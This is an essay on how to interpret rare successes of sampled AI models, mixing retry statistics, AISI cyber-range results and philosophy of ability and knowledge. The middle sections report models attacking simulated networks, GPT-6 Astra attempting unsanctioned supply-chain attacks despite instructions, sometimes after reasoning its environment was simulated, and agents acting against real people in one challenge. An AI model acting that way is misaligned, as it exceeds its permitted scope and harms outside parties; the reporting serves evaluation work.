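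Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If four wrong answers share the rest equally, at 15% each, a vote over 51 attempts picks the correct answer more than 95% of the time. If all the failures give the same wrong answer, the vote is right only about 7% of the time, much worse than the 40% from a single attempt. The success rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how often the model repeats the same wrong answer.

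On Naskręcki's problem, GPT-5.4 gave 0 as its answer in two of the 11 runs and the correct answer in one, so voting would have discarded the only success. A checker that had the correct answer, or could test a proposed one, would have kept that success.

Analyses and summaries are harder still, because they may have no short answer to count. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, from the newsletter tairc, describes an experiment by Cui and Alexander in which six models analysed the same data set, with ten attempts in each configuration. Some attempts with identical settings reached different conclusions about the research question because of choices such as which files to exclude or how to handle missing values. A reader who sees only one of these analyses finds it plausible and has no simple test for whether to reject it.

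### Attempts that cost money or cannot be undone

Retries can be expensive even with a perfect checker. At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 5%, the average cost of a success is $6,000, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires a budget of $17,700. That is a low price for solving a famous open problem but far too high for handling a customer's refund. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about long tasks, where an agent may eventually succeed but use too much time and computing power.

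For a single success to be enough, failed attempts must also do no harm. At $p = 0.05$, an average of 19 failures come before the first success. The system can delete failed draft proofs, but the damage from a wrong payment or a wrong email to a customer remains after a later attempt succeeds. In the business tasks described earlier, failed attempts often made changes that nobody had asked for.

Where possible, the remedy is to check an action before it takes effect, for example by letting the agent work on a copy of the database and applying only a version that passes. If the first attempt acts directly on the world, the success rate of a single attempt is what matters, and one success is far too little evidence of that rate.

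### Dangerous capabilities

Safety evaluators often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, and one genuine success is enough to establish that. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts by the model at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete all the steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

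AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The two counts alone don't show an improvement, because two versions with equal success rates would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. Either count is enough to show that the capability exists.

A failure supports a much weaker conclusion, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row 34% of the time. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, built around industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude from this that the model was unable to attack such systems, because it had got stuck in an ordinary office part of the network. The later version completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts. Results might have been better with a larger budget, because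 they were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

An attack that works 30% of the time can still be a serious threat, because an attacker can retry and usually knows when an attack has worked. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. A low success rate matters more in defended networks, where a failed attempt may alert someone who then blocks further attempts. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its success rates don't show how well retries would work against a real company.

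More recent results support more than a claim of possibility. AISI later built a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78%.

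However, all of those runs attacked the same network, so they show dependable success only on that network. A configuration error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no human defenders took part. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI regards the results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These positions are compatible because a lower bound on what a model can do is not an estimate of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

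### Ten clean runs

When evaluators look for unwanted behaviour, a few clean runs provide very little reassurance. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) tested for AISI whether models would attack outside software projects while trying to solve a simulated security challenge, with five runs of each scenario. GPT-6 Astra went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the figures as 29.2% and 6.3%.

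If the behaviour occurs in 6.3% of runs, an evaluator who does ten runs has a 52% chance of never seeing it, and needs 47 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Both figures assume a freshly chosen scenario for each run. An evaluator who ran one scenario ten times would be at least as likely to see nothing, because some scenarios provoke the behaviour much more than others.

Souly and colleagues reran the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, and Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When they added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include no attempts 43% of the time, and an evaluator who ran only ten could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

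These percentages don't measure how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. AISI had switched off safeguards designed to block such attacks, and Astra sometimes reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which may have made it more likely to attack. But some runs ended before the model could get further, so Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds for their own test. The calculation about clean runs still holds, because it applies to any behaviour this rare.

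AISI has also seen this problem outside a simulation. In an incident it disclosed in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. A single trial run beforehand would most likely have looked normal.

### Successes on display

Selective reporting can easily make a rare success look typical. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, someone who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to show. If exactly one run succeeds and the person also reports the 19 failures, readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 0.1% to 25%.

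Mathematics has had this problem all year. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and they call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. But eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had failed to solve, what the failed attempts cost or how much human guidance Astra received.

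The ten results are just as true and valuable without the missing numbers, but no one can estimate how likely Astra is to solve the next problem. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting the outcome for each one.

To interpret a displayed success, a reader needs to know:

- how many attempts anyone made at the problem, including abandoned ones and those with other prompts, settings or models
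- how many other problems they tried, and how they chose which one to show
- which model version, tools and budget produced the success, and what help people gave
- who or what judged it a success, and how often that judge accepts wrong answers
- whether a solution already existed where the model could have found it or learned it in training.

The last three are enough to judge whether the model can produce such a result, but without the first two, the display gives almost no information about how often it does.

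## What do theories of ability say about occasional success?

"Ifs and Cans" (1956), by J. L. Austin (collected in his *Philosophical Papers*, 1961), describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt that he is able to hole. Anthony Kenny, in a 1975 book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life but is not able to hit it. If both descriptions are right, a single success or failure does not show whether someone has an ability.

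Someone who had watched Kenny's darts player throw a million times, and knew his success rate exactly, would still deny that he is able to hit the bull, so the problem isn't weak evidence. A theory of ability therefore has to explain how high the success rate $p$ must be, and in which situations, before it is true that someone "can" do something.

### On the next pitch

"Can" has two common uses. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) write that "Jian can hit a home run" ascribes a general ability, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" ascribes a specific one. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific one because she has no racquet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin*, Austin also distinguished general abilities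 from the opportunity to use them and from particular uses of them.

"GPT-5.4 can solve Naskręcki's problem" is most naturally read as a claim about a general ability, but the one successful run directly shows only that the model solved it on that occasion. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, quotes a similar example from Tony Honoré. A typist who claims that she can type sixty words a minute means that she normally succeeds when she tries, not just that she once managed it by a fluke.

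Specific abilities can also come in degrees. Jaster imagines two equally good pianists, one of whom has drunk too much coffee and is a little shaky. The shaky pianist can still play a difficult piece now, but less well. For a sampled model, the degree of its specific ability on the next run could be $p$, the chance that the run succeeds. But once the sampling seed and everything else are fixed, the run will either succeed or fail, so the ability no longer comes in degrees.

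### Would, could and usually does

The simple conditional analysis goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore. On this account, someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried.

Austin's golfer is a counterexample to the analysis that someone has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. He was able to hole the putt, but he tried and missed. If each run of GPT-5.4 counts as a try, the analysis implies that the model had the ability on one run and lacked it on the other ten, although nothing about the model changed. A defender can reply that the analysis only covers specific abilities, meaning what someone can do in a particular situation, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability when he missed. But then the analysis gives no basis for predicting the next run.

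Keith Lehrer's counterexample describes a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, which is enough for ability on the conditional analysis, but she seems unable to take one because she cannot bring herself to choose it. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that some of the analysis's problems also affect a newer version, on which an ability is a disposition to succeed when trying.

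Under possibility accounts, which require less, someone is able to do something if they do it in at least one possible situation where some condition holds, such as that they have the same body and training. For a language model, the condition might fix the model, prompt and settings but leave the random draws open. Any $p$ above zero is then enough. By this standard, not only the golfer but also the darts player counts as able.

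Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a real model has given, yet it is able to do very little. It is able to produce those answers in a thin sense that the philosopher Alfred Mele calls simple ability. On his view, anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able, in this sense, to roll a six. He contrasts this with intentional ability, which requires some control over the result.

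Kenny's second objection to possibility accounts uses a pack of cards. Without looking at the faces, he can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but he cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one. On a possibility account, he has an ability if there is at least one possible situation in which he succeeds. Whenever he picks a card, it is either red or black, and his success with that colour would show that he is able to pick it. So the account implies that he has one of the two abilities he lacks.

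Success rates show where the argument goes wrong. He picks a red card with probability 0.5, a black card with probability 0.5 and one or the other with probability 1. If ability requires a success rate of, say, 90%, he has only the combined ability, as Kenny says. For any two results $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) \le P(A) + P(B)$$

so if the left side is above zero, at least one term on the right must be too. A requirement that $p$ be above zero therefore produces Kenny's problem, but any higher threshold can avoid it. Some defenders of possibility accounts have moved in this direction by requiring success across a whole set of similar situations. (A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random is in the same position as the card picker: it is sure to give one of the two answers but can't be relied on to give the right one.)

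According to Jaster's "success view," an agent has the ability to do something if and only if the agent succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to do it. Of the three accounts, only this one matches the ordinary judgment about both examples.

| Account | What it requires | Golfer who misses | Darts player who hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Success if the agent tries | Not able | Able |
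| Possibility account | $p$ above zero | Able | Able |
| Success view | $p$ above a threshold | Able | Not able |

The success view can apply to a language model whether or not the model has intentions. Jaster extends the view to abilities such as digestion, where a trigger takes the place of an intention, and a prompt could be the trigger for a model. Sampling also makes the proportion of successes easier to define for a model than for a person. A model's settings assign a probability to every response, but nobody knows how to count all the situations in which a golfer might putt.

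The proportion of successes still depends on which situations count as relevant. It is $p$ for a single item if they are repeated attempts at that item, and the average of $p$, which pass@1 measures, if they cover a whole class of items. Models A and B from earlier have the same average, so they have the general ability to the same degree, even though they behave differently on single items.

### Who sets the threshold

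On Jaster's view, the threshold depends on the context in which someone makes the claim. A poor driver may truthfully say "yes, I can drive" when asked to move a car across an empty car park, and "no" when asked to drive through a crowded city. Jaster compares this with "tall", which requires less height for a two-year-old than for a basketball player.

The standard for calling a model "able" can change with people's interests while its success rate stays the same, just as the standard for calling a child "tall" can change while the child's height stays the same. This comparison answers fairly well the objection that what a person is able to do can't depend on what other people happen to be interested in.

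But the speaker and the listener may have different standards. A developer who says that a model can process refunds may have a success rate of 80% in mind, whereas a shop may need 99.9%. Both could agree that the model can process refunds and still disagree about whether the shop should use it. The person harmed by a failure usually has the best reason to choose the threshold, and including the success rate in the claim avoids the confusion.

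Jaster also distinguishes two ways one agent can be better than another. Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds. A weather forecaster who is right nine times out of ten is more reliable than one who is right half the time. Achievement is how good the performance is, as when a pianist plays a piece superbly. How much each counts depends on the ability and the context. GPT-5.4 showed high achievement but low reliability in solving Naskręcki's problem. Readers who see a headline about this achievement can easily assume that the model is also reliable.

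### Babe Ruth and the red card

A person can have an ability and still fail at most attempts. Babe Ruth could clearly hit home runs, but he hit only 714 in 8,399 official at-bats, or about 8.5%. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in 1 of 11 attempts, or about 9%. If Ruth's rate was high enough to count as an ability, the model's doesn't seem too low.

No single threshold works for every ability. The card picker gets a red card 50% of the time but has no ability to pick one, while Ruth had the ability to hit home runs even though he succeeded far less often. The success view can allow for this because context may set a low threshold for home runs and a high one for picking cards. A comparison with chance explains why the thresholds differ. The card picker gets red just as often when he is hoping for black, so his intention makes no difference. An untrained person facing a major-league pitcher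 would hardly ever hit a home run, so Ruth's 8.5% rate reflects a lot of skill. By this standard, a model that solves a problem 9% of the time would also have a real ability if the answer is impractical to guess.

Ruth and GPT-5.4 differ in the evidence for their abilities. If Ruth's at-bats were independent attempts with a constant success rate, which is only roughly true, the 95% interval for that rate would be 7.9% to 9.1%. For GPT-5.4, it is 0.2% to 41%. Ruth also hit his home runs off many pitchers in many ballparks, whereas all 11 runs by GPT-5.4 were attempts at the same problem, so they provide little evidence about its ability to solve other problems of that kind.

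Babe Ruth had the general ability to hit home runs, but he would still probably fail to hit one in his next at-bat. A manager who needed one then could not rely on that ability.

### A model that "tries"

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to language models. Roughly, they say a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They develop the idea by asking what is wrong with a naive test, in which an evaluator asks a model one question under one set of conditions and decides from the result whether the model has the capability.

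Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may judge one vase correctly by luck, so he needs to succeed on a range of vases to show that he has the ability. If he fails, poor light may be the reason. Even a long run of correct answers could be a coincidence, for example if he has memorised these particular vases, or is sorting them by condition and all the forgeries happen to be in bad condition. Similarly, BERT, an early language model from 2018, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude shortcuts such as checking whether the two sentences shared words.

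Harding and Sharadin's full definition deals with all three problems. A model $M$ is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, $M$ reliably succeeds across questions whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for that explanation and leave open whether models really try to do anything.

They also propose a behavioural test for trying. It has two conditions:

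- the output changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task
- the output stays the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant.

If a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the symbol. If the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the model will still give the right answer, but it fails the first condition because it will also answer 57 when the numbers change. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may hit 57 by luck, but it fails the second condition because its answer will probably change when only the wording does.

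To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs on which it did not try, and calculate how reliably it succeeds on the rest. In terms of success rates, their definition amounts roughly to

$$\max_{B}\; P(\text{success} \mid \text{try}, B) \ge \theta$$

where $B$ is a set of background conditions and $\theta$ is the threshold for reliability. They do not give a value for $\theta$, because it depends on the capability. For something like hate speech, people may be concerned if a model produces it in any situation at all.

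It makes sense to discard outputs in which a model refuses. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests and complies competently with the other five. Its success rate is 5%, but it succeeds every time it tries, and a safety evaluator should want to know that. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Five attempts are few, and the model may comply only with the easy requests.

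The behavioural test works less well on a model that is randomly right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise makes a different mistake each time. An evaluator rewords each question once and keeps only the answers that stay the same. A right answer survives 80% of the time and a wrong answer never does, so the evaluator keeps 64% of the outputs, all of them correct. Because the test treats ordinary mistakes as if the model had not been trying, the evaluator concludes that the model never fails when it tries. With a success rate of 20%, the evaluator would keep 4% of the outputs and reach the same conclusion.

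A better version of the test for sampled models would be to ask the question many times in each wording and check whether the mix of answers stays the same across wordings. Harding and Sharadin's account allows such changes, because they offer their test as only one way to apply the definition. They also say that finding the best explanation of an output may require looking at the model's internal workings.

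They also use "reliably" to mean success across many questions rather than dependable success on one. Their procedure needs only one output per question under each set of conditions, so model A and model B would get the same result. A user who repeats a question, however, would notice the difference at once.

### Are the temperature and seed part of the model?

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into logits. The temperature, sampling method and random seed affect the output only after that function has produced the logits, so they count as background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin examines vases. Prompts also count as background conditions. Harding and Sharadin argue that this fits research practice, since researchers vary these things while still saying that they are testing the same model.

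Theories of ability treat the choice of which features belong to the model as largely a convention. Their rule is that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. This rule classifies temperature differently for some newer models. Claude Opus 5 rejects non-default temperatures, so for everyone outside Anthropic the temperature is now as fixed as the model itself.

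The seed is a harder case. The definition is met if there is some set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds. If the seed is one of those conditions, an evaluator could search for a seed that happens to produce the right answers. A model with a 60% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly gets all ten right with 0.6% of seeds. An evaluator who tries 1,000 seeds has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one that gets all ten right.

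Harding and Sharadin would presumably call this a coincidence, since a seed that happens to do well on ten questions will not keep that advantage on new ones. But it shows that evaluators should treat the seed and the temperature differently. A user can choose a good temperature in advance and expect it to help with new questions, but can't do this with a seed, so an evaluator should average over seeds rather than pick the best.

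Temperature can change what a model seems able to do. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview fixed 34% of software issues at temperature 1 but only 19% with greedy decoding. If being able to fix such issues means a success rate of at least 30%, the model has the ability at temperature 1 but not with greedy decoding.

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model is able because there is a temperature at which it passes. This is the right answer for many safety questions, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can pick the temperature that works best. But using the best score biases the estimate upward. If an evaluator runs a benchmark once at each of 11 temperatures, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2.4 points above the true average even if temperature makes no difference. Running the benchmark again at the chosen temperature removes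 this bias.

Customers care about the system they will use. Harding and Sharadin call what that system can do a deployment-specific ability. To test it, an evaluator fixes whatever the developer fixes and varies only what users can change, which is often just the prompt. DeepSWE-preview passes the 30% threshold if a company runs it at temperature 1, but not if the company uses greedy decoding.

A filter can have the same effect as a temperature setting. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer, the deployed system lacks the ability to give one, but the model inside it still has that ability. Philosophers call this masking. Their usual example is a fragile glass in protective packaging, which stays fragile even though it would not break if someone struck it.

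**Every setting.** A third option is to require success at all temperatures, which DeepSWE-preview would fail. This is too strict, because as the temperature rises without limit, the softmax formula makes every token equally likely and any model turns into UNIFORM. A more sensible version names a range, such as temperatures from 0 to 1, and leaves out extremes, just as nobody tests Kevin in total darkness. Simon Kittle's distinction between global and local abilities applies here. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a general ability, but a local one, and a model that works at only one temperature is similar.

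These three answers conflict only if "able" must mean the same thing in each. An attacker needs a model that is able in the first sense, a customer needs one that is able in the second, and someone who cannot predict the conditions of use needs one that is able in the third. A result at one sampling temperature does not show which of these senses apply to the model.

### Competence and performance

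The first answer relies on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does with it on an occasion. Kevin, for example, does not lose his eye for vases when he is distracted. Harding and Sharadin think that evaluators often confuse the two, and credit Firestone (2020) and Pavlick (2023) with similar points. A language model can do much better after a change of prompt, even though its parameters are the same, so it is natural to say that the new prompt revealed a competence that the old one hid.

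The distinction between competence and performance is useful but easy to abuse. If every failure can count as a performance problem, no result could ever show that a model lacks a competence. With people, there is usually some independent sign of interference, such as bad light or a lack of sleep, and removing the interference should improve the result. An evaluator can apply the same test to a model by naming the condition that supposedly interfered and showing that the success rate rises without it.

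Random sampling sometimes passes this test. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a model that gives the right answer the higher logit is always correct under greedy decoding. Its failures at temperature 1 come from the random draw, so it seems fair to call them performance errors. But if the right answer has the lower logit, the model's successes come from the random draw, and by the same reasoning they should be attributed to sampling.

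GPT-5.4's ten failures on Naskręcki's problem don't look like slips either, since most of them went wrong long before the last step. Another prompt or budget might make success common, but until someone finds one, the low success rate is also the best available evidence about the model's competence.

However, success rates cannot settle every question about competence. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's formula, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76% right. People will prefer the table if they think understanding consists in performance, and the formula if they think it depends on internal structure.

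The formula would do better on a test with times that are not in the table, which is a reason to choose test items outside the range a system may have memorised. For a user whose questions are all in the table, the 83% is still the better number.

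## Does a correct sampled answer show that the model knows it?

Someone can give a true answer without knowing it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses an example from Bertrand Russell. A clock has stopped at 8:14, and a woman happens to look at it at 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and she has a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right. But she doesn't know the time, because if she had looked a minute later, she would still have believed it was 8:14 and been wrong.

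A sampled answer may be right by luck. If a model gives the right answer on 3 runs out of 10 and a wrong one on the rest, a user who sees a right answer could easily have seen a wrong one.

Whether the model knows the answer is a separate question from whether a user who asks once and believes the answer knows it. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the user knows that the theorem is true even if the model found the proof by luck. Conversely, suppose someone has tampered with a website so that it replaces most of a model's answers with false ones. A user who happens to see an unaltered answer doesn't know that it is true, even if the model does.

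### Right by luck

For a long time, the standard analysis of knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck, and most philosophers now agree that such people lack knowledge. The stopped clock is a case of this kind.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, asked what makes a belief justified. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. His belief could not be false, because mathematical truths are true in all circumstances, but it isn't justified. Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes a belief. Guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation produce many errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths.

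A model can reach the right number by a muddled argument, and a mathematics benchmark that grades only the final number will still mark the answer correct.

### What four theories imply for a sampled answer

Suppose a user asks a model for a composer's birth year, and every run ends in a definite answer, right or wrong. For now, everything the model does with this exact prompt at fixed settings counts as one process. Four theories of knowledge differ on whether the model knows the year when it answers correctly.

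| Theory | Correct on 30% of runs | Correct on 90% | Correct on 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism | Not knowledge | Probably knowledge | Knowledge |
| Sensitivity | The rate doesn't settle it | The rate doesn't settle it | The rate doesn't settle it |
| Safety, with no errors nearby | Not knowledge | Not knowledge | Passes, if only the sampling varies |
| Safety, with few errors nearby | Not knowledge | Passes | Passes |
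| Competence | Possibly knowledge | Possibly knowledge | Possibly knowledge |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives a simple form of process reliabilism, in which a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process formed it. Goldman does not require perfect reliability and thinks that our ordinary standard is vague. Answering correctly 30% of the time is clearly not reliable enough, and 90% probably is. At 90%, the wrong answers come from the same process as the right ones, so they are justified but false.

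Reliability in this sense is the share of a process's beliefs that are true, and it can differ from the success rate $p$. Suppose a model answers correctly on 30% of runs and says it doesn't know on the rest. Its success rate is 30%, but everything it asserts is true, so a reliabilist could count each correct answer as knowledge. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about knowledge should therefore report wrong answers separately from refusals to answer.

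*Modal Security* (2020) defines Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition relative to a method. A belief is sensitive if the same method would not still have led to it had it been false. Suppose the composer was born in 1881. If the true year had been 1883, the model's training texts would presumably have given 1883, and the model would hardly ever have answered 1881. The answer 1881 can then be sensitive, or very nearly so, even if the model gives it on only 30% of runs.

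A model that answers "before 1900" whenever it is asked when a composer was born will be right on 100% of runs about a composer born before then. Its answer still fails the sensitivity test, because it would have given the same answer if the composer had been born in 1950. The success rate doesn't measure sensitivity, because it counts how often the model gives a true answer, and sensitivity depends on how often the model would give that answer if it were false.

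Nozick also required that the person would still hold the belief in slightly different circumstances in which it was true. An answer that appears on 30% of runs fails this second condition, and it is doubtful whether one that appears on 90% meets it. Sensitivity doesn't help with mathematics, because a theorem could not be false. Every true belief about a theorem therefore meets the sensitivity condition trivially, including Nelson's.

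Safety requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as its foremost defenders. Philosophers usually explain "easily" in terms of nearby possible worlds, which are situations only slightly different from the actual one. For a sampled model, a different random draw is about the smallest possible difference.

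Taken literally, though, the condition accepts correct answers that the model rarely gives. The composer's birth year is the same on every run, so the model is right whenever it answers 1881, and its wrong answers on other runs don't count because they name other years. To exclude such cases, a defender of safety has to ask whether the same method could easily have given any false answer to the question. A correct answer that the model gives on 30% of runs then fails. One that it gives on 90% of runs fails if safety allows no errors in nearby worlds, but passes on Pritchard's version, which *Safety, The Lottery Puzzle, and Misprinted Lottery Results* (2009) describes as requiring the belief to be true in most of them. Even a rate of 100% is not always enough, because the question could easily have been worded slightly differently, and the model might then have answered wrongly.

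Sosa later put competence at the centre of his theory and illustrated it with an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back onto the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa holds that someone knows something if their belief is true because of their competence.

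Sosa's theory is the most favourable to a rare success. GPT-5.4's one successful run on Naskręcki's problem contained a complete solution, so its answer appears to be right because of the reasoning. A hit by Kenny's hopeless darts player would not be apt. However, Sosa takes a competence to be a disposition to succeed reliably enough under suitable conditions, so a critic could object that a model failing ten times out of eleven doesn't have one.

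A high success rate does not guarantee that an answer is apt either. Vandenburgh describes a system that detected Covid in chest x-rays partly from the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Its images of healthy and infected patients came from different collections, and this space differed between them, so the system could be right for reasons unrelated to the disease.

An evaluator can't always rely on a model's own explanation to find out why it was right. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, gave language models two kinds of optimisation task. In one, where the models could observe little of what determined the outcome, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In the other, their explanations were correct more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. A wrong explanation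 doesn't prove that a success was luck, since people also do things well that they explain badly, but it removes one reason to think the success wasn't luck.

### Which process produced the answer?

The verdicts above all depend on treating the relevant process as this exact prompt at fixed settings. An equally true description of the process would give it a different reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman raised it himself, noting that a type of process might be so narrow that it has only one instance, which would make it either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

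In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) argue that reliabilists cannot solve the generality problem. In their main example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that forms her belief can be described as vision, as recognising a tree from its leaves, or as classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since she is looking through a pane of glass. Vision is fairly reliable, and recognising maples from their leaves is more so, but people are generally bad at classifying trees behind solid obstructions. Until someone says which description counts, reliabilism does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified, and Conee and Feldman call the theory "radically incomplete".

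The same thing happens with a single sampled answer. Suppose a user has 1,000 factual questions. The model is right in 99% of attempts on 900 of them. The other 100 are about the birth years of little-known musicians, and the model averages 59% on those. It is right 40% of the time on the question about one organist. The user asks this question once and gets the correct year.

| Description of the process | Share of answers that are correct |
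|---|---|
| Answering this user's factual questions | 95% |
| Answering questions about little-known musicians' birth years | 59% |
| Answering this prompt at this temperature | 40% |
| Answering this prompt with this sampling seed on a deterministic server | 100% |

If a process must be right at least 90% of the time to be reliable, the answer counts as knowledge under the first and last descriptions but not under the second and third. Further testing would not resolve this conflict, because all four figures are correct.

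Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, its verdicts must be plausible, and it must not include a judgement about the quality of the belief. The third condition rules out saying that the model is "recalling" when it knows and "hallucinating" when it doesn't, which many people would find natural, because those descriptions assume the verdict that reliability was supposed to explain.

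The narrowest description fails the second condition. Conee and Feldman imagine that Smith and Jones both identify an elm from the tiny notches around a leaf. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. Since only elms have exactly those notches, the narrowest type of process is equally reliable for both of them, and Jones's lucky guess counts as much as Smith's expertise. The result is even stranger in mathematics, where any process that can only end in one true theorem is perfectly reliable. A model run with a fixed prompt and seed on a deterministic server is such a process, so a single lucky success is enough to make it perfectly reliable.

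Judging whether a model knows something by its success rate with the exact prompt and temperature used is principled and refers only to facts about the software, but it makes the verdict depend on details that seem irrelevant. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, a more polite prompt greatly changed GPT-4o's success rate on some science questions, and it seems wrong that politeness should decide whether a model knows some physics. Greedy decoding causes another problem, because on a deterministic server it makes every success rate either 0% or 100%.

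One improvement is to require reliability at two levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Goldman's 1986 book combined local reliability, in situations close to the one in question, with global reliability, across all or many uses of a method. The answer about the organist would then fail the local requirement despite the model's 95% average. But someone still has to decide which situations count as close enough.

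Michael Bishop argues that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism, because anyone who reflects on whether to trust a belief also has to choose a description. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disagrees and argues that process reliabilism has a problem of its own. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats part of the dispute as empirical, since it depends on how much people agree about how reliable a process is.

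An evaluator can narrow the choice considerably by considering how the model will be used. A user who cannot pick the seed and doesn't care about the exact wording needs a rate averaged over seeds and wordings. Someone who will ask questions on many topics may also need the broader average. This gives each user a useful number, but it doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because the answer still depends on what the user plans to do.

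The evaluator has to choose a description before seeing the results. Conee and Feldman compare reliabilists who pick a description case by case to someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and decides which type is suitable after seeing which horse won. Likewise, an evaluator who chose a description after seeing the model get the organist's birth year right could report any figure from 40% to 100%.

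### A ticket that will almost certainly lose

The lottery problem suggests that these problems matter even when reliability is 99% or more. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be 99.9999% sure that it will lose, but most people would say that she doesn't know it will lose until she hears the result. If she reads the result in a newspaper, she does know, although newspapers probably misprint results more often than once in a million times. So knowledge can't simply be a matter of high probability.

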